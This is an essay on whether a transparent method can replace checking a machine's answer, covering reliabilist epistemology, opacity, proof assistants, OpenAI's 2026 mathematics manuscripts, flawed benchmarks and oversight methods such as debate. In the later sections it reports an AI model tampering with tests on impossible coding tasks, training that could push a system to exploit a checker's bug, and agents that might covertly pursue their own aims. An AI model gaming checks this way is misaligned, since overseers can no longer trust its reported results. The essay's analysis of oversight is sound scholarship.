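# Can a transparent method replace checking the answer when we trust a machine's judgement?

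## The question and three grounds for trusting a machine's judgement

A machine judgement is a computer system's answer to a question of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Doctors, scientists, courts and officials have to decide whether to believe such answers, often without understanding how the system works. They can check the answer itself, examine how the system reached it and judge whether that method is sound, or rely on how often the system has been right before. The question is whether examining the method can replace checking the answer, which matters most when nobody can check the answer.

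The word "trust" covers more than this question needs. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) analyse trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. A patient relies on a physician's competence but also expects the physician to act in the patient's interest, and may feel betrayed if the physician does not. We rely on a light bulb too, but cannot sensibly feel betrayed when it fails. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever supply the extra factor, but believing an answer requires only reliance. Durán and Pozzi also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. People can trust someone untrustworthy for a long time. Durán and Pozzi cite a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, very likely with her patients'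 full trust.

### A proof, a scan and a forecast

In September 2026 OpenAI published a mathematical proof that one of its internal AI systems had found. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents it as settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the standard equations of fluid motion, a question that had been open for roughly ninety years. The proof concludes that it can, because the velocity can become infinite in a finite time. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, around 10,000 AI agents worked on the equations at once and reached the solution after 88 hours. Rewriting the proof for Lean, a computer system that verifies mathematical arguments, and running the verification took another 17 hours.

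Content verification means checking whether a particular answer is right without having to trust whoever produced it. The checker may be a person, a program or a test. A proof is the easiest example to picture. A mathematician can go through its steps, and anyone can rerun the published Lean version, without taking OpenAI's word for the result. Press reports disagreed on how much checking remained. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the matter as settled on the day of the announcement, whereas Mint stressed that independent mathematicians had yet to examine the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but could draw very little understanding from it.

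The scan is an invented but ordinary case. A program examines an image of a patient's chest and reports a malignant tumour. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue, can verify the report, but it is invasive, and the doctor wanted the reading partly to help decide whether to do one. Most patients whose scans the program calls clear will not have a biopsy, so the tumours it misses will be found late or never. Content verification is therefore possible here, but only after the doctor has decided whether to do a biopsy, and it covers the program's reports of tumours better than its reports of clear scans.

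The hospital may well have a track record, which is a count of how often the system was right on past cases whose answers became known. A single percentage is a poor summary of it. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out that many uses require separate limits for false alarms and missed cases, and that these limits depend on what is at stake. The doctor may also have some method transparency, which is access to the procedure, data, inner workings or stated reasoning behind the machine's judgement. She might learn which hospitals supplied the images the program learned from, or see a picture that highlights the region of the scan that most influenced the result.

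For the forecast, suppose a system concludes in 2026 that a coastal city will lose a tenth of its inhabitants by 2046. The city council has to decide now whether to build a new hospital. It can verify the population figures that went into the forecast and redo the arithmetic, but it can't check the answer until 2046. The system also has no track record of twenty-year forecasts, because it is less than twenty years old. It may have done well on hundreds of one-year forecasts, but how much that should increase the council's trust in a twenty-year forecast is an open question. The council might, however, be able to inspect the entire method, including every assumption about births, flooding and migration and every step from there to the conclusion.

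The proof also allows a kind of transparency, though it is easy to mistake which kind. Reading the proof lets a person assess an argument for the answer, but they could read all of it and still know almost nothing about how 10,000 agents found that argument, and so about what caused the answer.

### Testimony, justification and reliability

A council that believes the forecast because the system gave it is much like a person who believes what a friend says. Philosophers call this kind of learning testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with two cases. You hear that your team won last night from a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, or you hear it from a stranger you know nothing about. Believing the friend is clearly reasonable, but philosophers disagree about the stranger. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive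 reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Otherwise the hearer trusts Alice because of what Bill says and Bill because of what Carly says, and the chain either never ends or circles back. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless something counts against it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended the generous view by arguing that human beings have a natural disposition to tell the truth and some sense of when not to believe others. This defence does not extend to machines without further argument, because a machine's disposition to give true answers depends on how its makers built it. People therefore have good cause to look for positive reasons to trust a machine's judgement. Those reasons also have to fit the subject. Friends tend to be very reliable about which music they like and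 less reliable about politics, and a system's success in one field may similarly be a poor guide to its reliability in another.

Such reasons are meant to give a belief justification, which separates a well-founded belief from a guess that happens to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a man, Arthur, who has good evidence for a conclusion but believes it only because he hopes it is true. His belief lacks justification because the evidence plays no part in why he holds it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman concluded from such cases in 1979 that justification depends on whether the process that led to the belief is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. Perception and careful reasoning meet this standard, but wishful thinking does not. Goldman set no exact threshold, though the share of true beliefs must be well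 above half.

Goldman's account does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, disagree about whether it should. Internalists, in the most common version of their view, hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer through reflection. Externalists allow facts the believer has no access to to count as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes the standard test case, which comes from Laurence BonJour. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. BonJour expects us to agree that this belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it.

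Externalists have answered with cases that favour their view. In one, from Amia Srinivasan, a young woman of Arab descent leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot name anything he did to show it, but he is racist, and she has picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan judges that the woman's belief is justified and that she knows her host is racist. Other externalists concede the Norman case and require both that the source be reliable and that the believer meet some further condition.

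Suppose we replace Norman's gift with a scan-reading program that is right 99 times in 100, and give it to a doctor who knows nothing about it. She would be fully justified in believing its reading if a reliable source is enough, but not, or at least not yet, if she must be able to see what justifies her.

Internalism corresponds only loosely to method transparency, and externalism only loosely to track records. An internalist requires the doctor to be aware of her reasons, and a table of the program's past results can be one of those reasons even if she doesn't know how the program works. An externalist will value a visible method only if people who judge machines by their methods end up with mostly true beliefs. Part of the confusion comes from the word "internal". When Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes transparency as a form of internal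 justification, he means internal to the algorithm, not to the user's mind.

Schmidt and Blatt keep these senses apart. They add that someone who has to act on a result can't check from outside her own position whether the system is reliable, so she has to give reasons for thinking that it is. This holds even under computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief in a computer's output even if the process is opaque. They also argue that reliability belongs to the machine and its user together. If a robot's display reads "door, 100%", a novice may treat this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs for one person and an unreliable way for another.

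### Epistemic opacity

A machine's method is usually called epistemically opaque when a person doesn't know fully how it works. Most later writers start from the definition Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A program may be less opaque to its developer than to the doctor, and it may become clear after a month of study. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

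The word "relevant" matters because one needs to know only the parts of a process that matter to the result, and people can disagree about which parts those are. Humphreys gives the example of a proof in which one mathematician regards a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it so trivial that the proof could do without it. He thinks the case is clear for computer simulations, since "no human can examine and justify every element of the computational processes" behind their output. In an earlier book, which Durán quotes, he attributed the difficulty to speed. If a computation could be slowed down until a person could inspect each step, it would become transparent in principle. But scientists use computers because they need the speed, and Humphreys concluded that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency.

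The slowed-down computation shows that people can have access to every step of a method without understanding it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a computer could track every molecule in a glass of water and leave us with a mountain of tape in which we could not recognise turbulence or temperature. To account for this problem, the philosopher Beisbart proposed in 2021 measuring a method's opacity by how difficult people find it to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The Navier–Stokes proof shows why the choice between these definitions matters. Every step of it is on the page, yet Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, "The paper is not written for humans." A reader could come to know each of the proof's relevant elements, as Humphreys's definition requires, and still find it hard to see why the result holds.

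### What "substitute" could mean

People who say that a transparent method can replace checking the answer may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

The boldest claim, the replacement claim, is that checking the answer becomes unnecessary once the method is visible and looks sound. The doctor who has studied how the program works could then skip the biopsy. To support this claim, researchers would need questions with known answers and two groups of people who do not know them. One group would see only the method and the other would check the answers. The researchers would then count how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected. The claim gains support if the first group makes about as few mistakes as the second. It also needs evidence that the machine used the method on display, because a sound method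 that played no part in producing the answer does not show how the machine works. If methods that looked sound regularly produced wrong answers, that would count heavily against the claim.

A more modest claim is that a visible method adds support where checking is possible but incomplete. Durán recounts a well-known example in which a program meant to tell huskies from wolves had come to rely on the snow in the background of the pictures. Someone who spot-checked its answers on similar pictures could easily miss this, but examining what drove the classifications would expose it. To test the claim, researchers would give two groups the same partial check and show the method to only one of them. If that group catches more errors, seeing the method helped. It could also catch fewer, because seeing a plausible method might make people less careful with their check. A study that measures only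 how confident people feel therefore couldn't test the claim.

The last claim is a fallback, that the method is the best remaining ground for trust when nobody can check the answer. Carlsmith makes a related point about AI research in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, where he writes that evaluating the process matters more as the ability to evaluate the output weakens. The claim already matters in practice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) criticises a plan to hand more and more AI safety research to AI agents after people have confirmed that the agents are not covertly pursuing their own aims. Confirming this about the agents leaves open whether any particular finding is right.

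The fallback claim compares relying on a transparent method with relying on a track record on neighbouring questions and with withholding judgement. It concerns questions whose answers nobody knows, so it can't be tested directly. Researchers would have to use stand-ins, such as forecasts from decades ago whose dates have passed. They could show these to judges who know the method but not the outcome, then check whether the judges' ratings of the methods picked out the accurate forecasts better than the forecasters' earlier records did. Old forecasts came from people and much simpler models, so applying the results to a present-day AI system would need a separate argument. Even if the ratings clearly did better, the city council would still have to decide whether to act on the forecast, because the best ground available for trusting a forecast about 2046 may still be too weak to justify building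 a hospital.

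## Checking the answer itself

If people could always check an answer cheaply, they would have little reason to study the method behind it. For some questions they can, even when the answer took years to find. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, as prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and itself divides it exactly. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that Mersenne was wrong, but his test was indirect and did not yield a divisor. Then, in October 1903, Frank Nelson Cole presented two divisors to the American Mathematical Society:

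193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2^67 − 1

According to a possibly embellished story, Cole did the multiplication on a blackboard in silence and later said that the search for the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Every prime divisor of 2^67 − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134, which narrows the search. Even so, Cole's smaller factor is the 1,445,580th number of that form, so trying them in order would take over a million long divisions. Cole had quicker methods, but a sceptic can check his answer with one multiplication, which takes a few minutes by hand.

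The sceptic doesn't need to know how Cole found the factors. Their product is the same whether he found them by theory, by luck or by copying a rival, so studying his method would add nothing to the case that the number is composite (not prime). The multiplication does not show that the two factors are themselves prime, which takes separate work.

Computer scientists suspect that for a large family of problems, finding an answer is unavoidably harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP question. Often, too, one answer is easy to check while the opposite answer is not. If Cole had concluded that 2^67 − 1 was prime, he would have had no multiplication to write on the blackboard, and his audience would have had to repeat his search for divisors or trust him. Mathematicians have since found short proofs that a number is prime, but these rest on more theory than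 a multiplication does.

### Answers that come with a witness

A certifying algorithm outputs a witness with each answer, meaning extra data that lets the user confirm the answer by a simple check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) surveyed the idea in *Certifying algorithms*. For example, an ordinary program that computes the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both, outputs 21. A certifying program also outputs the numbers −3 and 7. The user confirms that 21 divides both numbers (1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21) and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide that sum, which is 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. Once the user understands this argument, checking each new answer takes only arithmetic.

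Mehlhorn and Näher came to the idea after their own software made a mistake. Their library included a program that tested whether a network of points and lines is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In the early 1990s they received a network together with a drawing that had no crossings, but the program reported that the network was non-planar. A later version supplied a witness with each answer. The witness was a drawing if the network was planar, and otherwise one of two small patterns, found within the network, that can't be drawn without a crossing. A valid witness shows that the program's current answer is right, even if the program still contains bugs, but gives no assurance about the next answer.

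Some witnesses are too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, and the witness is a list of which group each number belongs to. The proof for 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes, which a second program can check but a person cannot.

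### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants such as Lean extend the same approach to mathematics in general. Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They first write the claim in Lean's formal language, where every term has an exact definition. They then write a proof, usually as a series of instructions: factor the expression into (x − 1)²(x + 1), note that a square is never negative, and note that x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1. Lean expands these instructions into a full derivation, in which every step applies a basic rule or an earlier theorem. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks the derivation and rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

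A person, an AI system or a random search can write the instructions, and nobody has to trust the writer, because bad instructions lead to a derivation that the kernel rejects. But Lean also lets authors leave gaps to fill later, using the keyword "sorry", and add assumptions of their own. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to confirm that the author did neither.

### The four-colour theorem

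The best-known dispute about checking by computer concerns the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed, mostly by hand, that it would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that any map containing it could be shrunk to a smaller map whose four-colouring would extend to the original. Therefore no map needs five colours. The computation took over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

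The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He argued that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it holds. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon, who first gives proofs that the others can follow and later only reports that he has verified a result. His colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that relying on Appel and Haken's computer was much the same, and that the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability helps people find out whether something is a proof but is not part of what makes it one. If Teller is right, a computer gives mathematicians another way to find out, without changing what a proof is.

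Hand checking isn't safe under either position. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In the 1990s, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to study Appel and Haken's proof, but gave up and produced their own, which used 633 arrangements. They wrote that, as far as they knew, no one had independently checked even the part of the original meant for human readers.

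In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The proof covered both the human reasoning and the computation. A reader no longer has to trust a program written for this one theorem, but still has to trust Coq's kernel, the hardware and the formal definitions of a map and a colouring. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of one critical bug a year in the kernel. Still, many people use the same kernel for unrelated work, so its bugs have a good chance of being found, and a bug would undermine this proof only if the proof depended on it.

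So Tymoczko was right that verification ends in trust, but the trust is in a checker whose record other people can examine, not in whoever produced the answer. A mathematician who thought Gonthier careless or dishonest would have just as much reason to accept the theorem, as long as she had read the formal statement and run the proof through the checker herself.

### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published proofs of ten open results. It said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, and that it took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it published another 722 manuscripts, with far less preparation. They were written largely by the unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated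 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

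OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reported that he was worried about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half of the total.

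Reading those proofs is slow and sometimes fruitless. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told journalists that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported, in an article published in Portuguese as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, that a senior colleague had tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it straight in the bin as a journal editor. An expert who cannot follow a proof cannot use it to check the result, even when the full proof is available. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not provided that check either. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers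 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that it had not endorsed the findings.

For results that have a Lean proof, the kernel determines whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what the mathematicians meant, because the kernel has no access to their intentions. If someone defines a term slightly wrongly, Lean may verify a theorem that is true but easier than the intended one, or about something else. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions may fill a few pages while the proof fills hundreds.

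Even when the kernel accepts a Lean proof, the written argument it was translated from may be wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed with small examples in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a wrong proof of the claim about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for a version in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The model found the right factors without saying so and returned a correct Lean proof, which the kernel accepted. In a second example, the written proof and the Lean proof were both correct but used different arguments.

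Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere both a bound and the argument for it differ. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they conclude that the paper's intermediate steps still need ordinary peer review. They also prove that faithful translation from natural language is, in general, harder than any computational problem, though this is a worst-case result and does not rule out careful translation of a particular paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen himself thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models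 may have produced two distinct proofs.

The case is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge an answer by the reasoning shown with it. The answer has passed a strict check, but the argument printed in the paper may differ from the one that passed, so readers who study the paper to see why the theorem holds could be studying an argument that no machine has verified. The check also doesn't show how the model worked. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget quotes Sutherland's reply that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

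A later dispute was about what a formal statement means. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying modern particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. They released it about a month later, after their decision to keep it private had caused controversy. Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complained that the committee's assessments of the existence part mainly confirmed that the Lean version agreed with the written claims. He rejects OpenAI's view that those claims amount to half of the Millennium problem. Woit is a persistent critic, and he was responding quickly to a long document. But a physicist could accept every line of Lean and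 still agree with him, since he disputes what the theorem means.

### Tests that reject right answers

Outside mathematics, the checker is usually a test that somebody has to write. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real software projects. An AI system receives a description of a fault and writes a repair, and automatic tests then check whether the repair works. The set is called "Verified" because OpenAI first paid professional developers to read the tasks and remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

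In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks, the 27.6% that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the tasks where flawed tests were most likely to turn up. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would have had bad tests. For well over a year, researchers had been counting some correct repairs as failures. OpenAI also found that the leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a passing repair did not always show that the model had worked it out.

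A test can also be too lenient. A repair may pass because nobody wrote a test for the case in which it fails, or because the AI system tampered with the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Such behaviour makes a checker's good record less reassuring. A rare fault in a proof assistant's kernel hardly matters while people write proofs in good faith, since they would find it only by accident. But if a developer trains an AI system on millions of attempts and rewards it whenever the checker accepts a proof, the training may lead the system to the fault.

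A flawed check is still useful. A doctor whose biopsy results are wrong once in a hundred times knows much more than one who has no biopsy results. But a study that measures how well people judge methods needs an answer key, and if that key is wrong in 16% of cases, some of the apparent mistakes will be errors in the key.

### From crisp tasks to hard-to-supervise ones

Proofs and programs are among the easiest answers to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, borrowing a distinction from the AI researcher Jan Leike, calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, few people could write exact rules for deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but almost anyone can tell by looking. A fuzzy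 task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the result is also systematically flawed, so that asking more people or asking them to look harder may not help.

Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, largely agreed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, so a poll of them would have given the wrong answer with high confidence. They changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics could correct this error because later experiments could contradict its judgements. According to the same paper, psychology corrects its errors less reliably because its hypotheses are harder to test.

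One piece of work often contains several kinds of task. Whether a theorem in one of OpenAI's manuscripts follows from the axioms is a crisp question. Finding out whether the theorem is new requires a literature search, and good mathematicians will disagree about whether it is important. Even running an experiment, which looks crisp, involves choices about what to measure and how to interpret an odd result. The institute is concerned that errors in such choices may go undetected when AI agents carry out much of the research.

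An answer can have a clear criterion for correctness even if nobody can check it today. The city council's population forecast can be checked against a count of the inhabitants, and we can't do that yet only because the forecast is for 2046. A report on why people left the city could remain open to dispute even after every record is available.

### Checking with help

When an answer is too long or difficult for a person to check alone, it may be possible to help them check it. An explanation sometimes helps, if it points to something they can test. Three more systematic methods are breaking the answer into parts, having a machine look for faults, and having two machines argue against each other.

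Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Judging a summary of a novel ordinarily requires reading the novel. In their system, a language model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, people rated the model's summaries against the short texts they were based on, which took minutes per summary. The resulting book summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books, but they often lacked coherence. People who check one piece at a time will find it hard to notice that the full summary has missed the point of the story.

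*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, is a good test of machine critics. The researchers hired contractors to insert subtle faults into computer code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so they knew which faults a critic should find. They then trained a model to write criticisms that pointed out such faults. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the model caught more faults than the paid reviewers did. It also reported faults that did not exist. Teams of a person and the model caught about as many real faults as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

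The user can check a specific criticism directly, as with Cole's factors. If a critic points out that a program crashes when its input is an empty list, the user can run it on an empty list and see whether it crashes. But when the critic reports no faults, the user learns only that this critic found none. Vague criticism is not much more useful. Lee, the Monash mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results in OpenAI's October release, and it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Unless the critic also identifies a false step, the reader has only two machines' conflicting claims to go on.

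Debate, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is meant to deal with this by giving two AI systems a reason to expose each other's errors. The systems defend opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than either. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, so the honest side can always narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle.

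Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Each question was about a long story and had one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate. Guessing would give 50%. Language models acting as judges went from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, apparently because true answers were easier to defend.

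Later results are more modest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. When the adviser's side was assigned at random, debate did better than consultancy across their tasks. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and programming. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, about which many of their human judges already held firm views. Debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent, and the gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics. All of these experiments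 used models much weaker than those of late 2026. They also relied on questions with known answers, so they cannot show how debate performs when nobody knows the truth.

Khan's judges had an advantage that many judges would lack, because the disputes usually came down to a sentence in a story, and anyone who can read can judge that. By contrast, one step in the Navier–Stokes paper is that the four extra derivatives leave a series whose terms shrink fast enough for its sum to be finite. A debater could divide this step into smaller ones, but a layperson would still need to know what a derivative and a series are. If the debater continued down to Lean's basic rules, the layperson could check each step mechanically, but there would be far too many to check, and she would no longer see what they had to do with fluids. She might learn the missing mathematics over several years, but she would then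 be relying on training that a layperson lacks.

Experts can also know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the error in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after running practice debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument that contains an error somewhere, without knowing where. The honest debater cannot find the error either, and each step looks plausible to the judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one system breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than the opponent, but only if the argument is stable, which roughly means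 that small errors in those estimates do not overturn the conclusion.

Other claims are hard to check in parts because the difficulty lies in how the parts combine. Suppose three studies support the forecast that the city will lose a tenth of its people, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If all three depend on the same assumption about flooding, and that assumption is the only thing likely to be wrong, the chance is 20%. A judge could examine each study separately and find no fault. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing debate and decomposition schemes have no good way of handling such shared errors. To estimate how much the studies' errors overlap, someone has to know the field well enough to recognise an assumption that the studies may not state.

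## From a visible method to a trustworthy answer

A city council that can't check a population forecast, even with help, may still be able to find out how the system produced it. The conclusions it can draw depend on which part of the system it sees and on several assumptions that connect a good method to a true answer.

### What there is to see

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion when a particular computer ran the code on particular data.

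Suppose the council learns its forecasting system's algorithm, which adds births and arrivals to the population each year and subtracts deaths and departures. A programming mistake could still make the code count every departing family twice, and the council would have to understand the code to notice. Even if the code is right, someone may have loaded the population figures for 2016 instead of 2026, which would show only in the record of that run.

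Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, scientists build climate models by joining smaller models of the atmosphere, the oceans and the ice, and they add patches, which may have no basis in climate theory, to make the parts work together. Someone who knows the theory therefore doesn't fully know what the program computes. It is also possible to follow the code line by line without seeing what the lines achieve together.

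For systems that learn from data, "the algorithm" can mean two things. Developers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts the system during training, and training produces another algorithm, which reads the scans. Developers can know the learning algorithm perfectly and have little idea how the learned one distinguishes a tumour from a shadow. In a neural network, the learned algorithm is a large set of numerical weights. As with Humphreys's slowed-down computation, following every step would not show why those weights usually give the right answer.

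Developers can also disclose the training data and procedure, such as which hospitals supplied the scans, who labelled them and whether a biopsy confirmed the labels. This can suggest where the program will fail, though it does not reveal how the program reads a scan. Looking inside the system can sometimes reveal a gap in the data. Researchers at Google made an image-recognition network generate pictures of what it had learned to classify as a dumbbell, and the pictures included parts of arms. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it.

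A language model can also state its reasoning before its final answer, in text that researchers call its chain of thought. Most users can follow this text, unlike code or weights. But the model generates the text the same way it generates the answer, so the text may not describe what led to the answer.

### Models simple enough to read

If a method is short enough to display in full, users need no separate explanation of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build such models, which she calls interpretable, wherever a wrong decision can do serious harm. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to face another arrest. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner treats the calculation as a trade secret. Rudin compares it with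 a short list of rules for the same task:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list with the lowest value of

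share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the list gains another rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them, and it found the best list in under a minute. On the Broward County data, the list has about the same rates of false alarms and missed cases as COMPAS.

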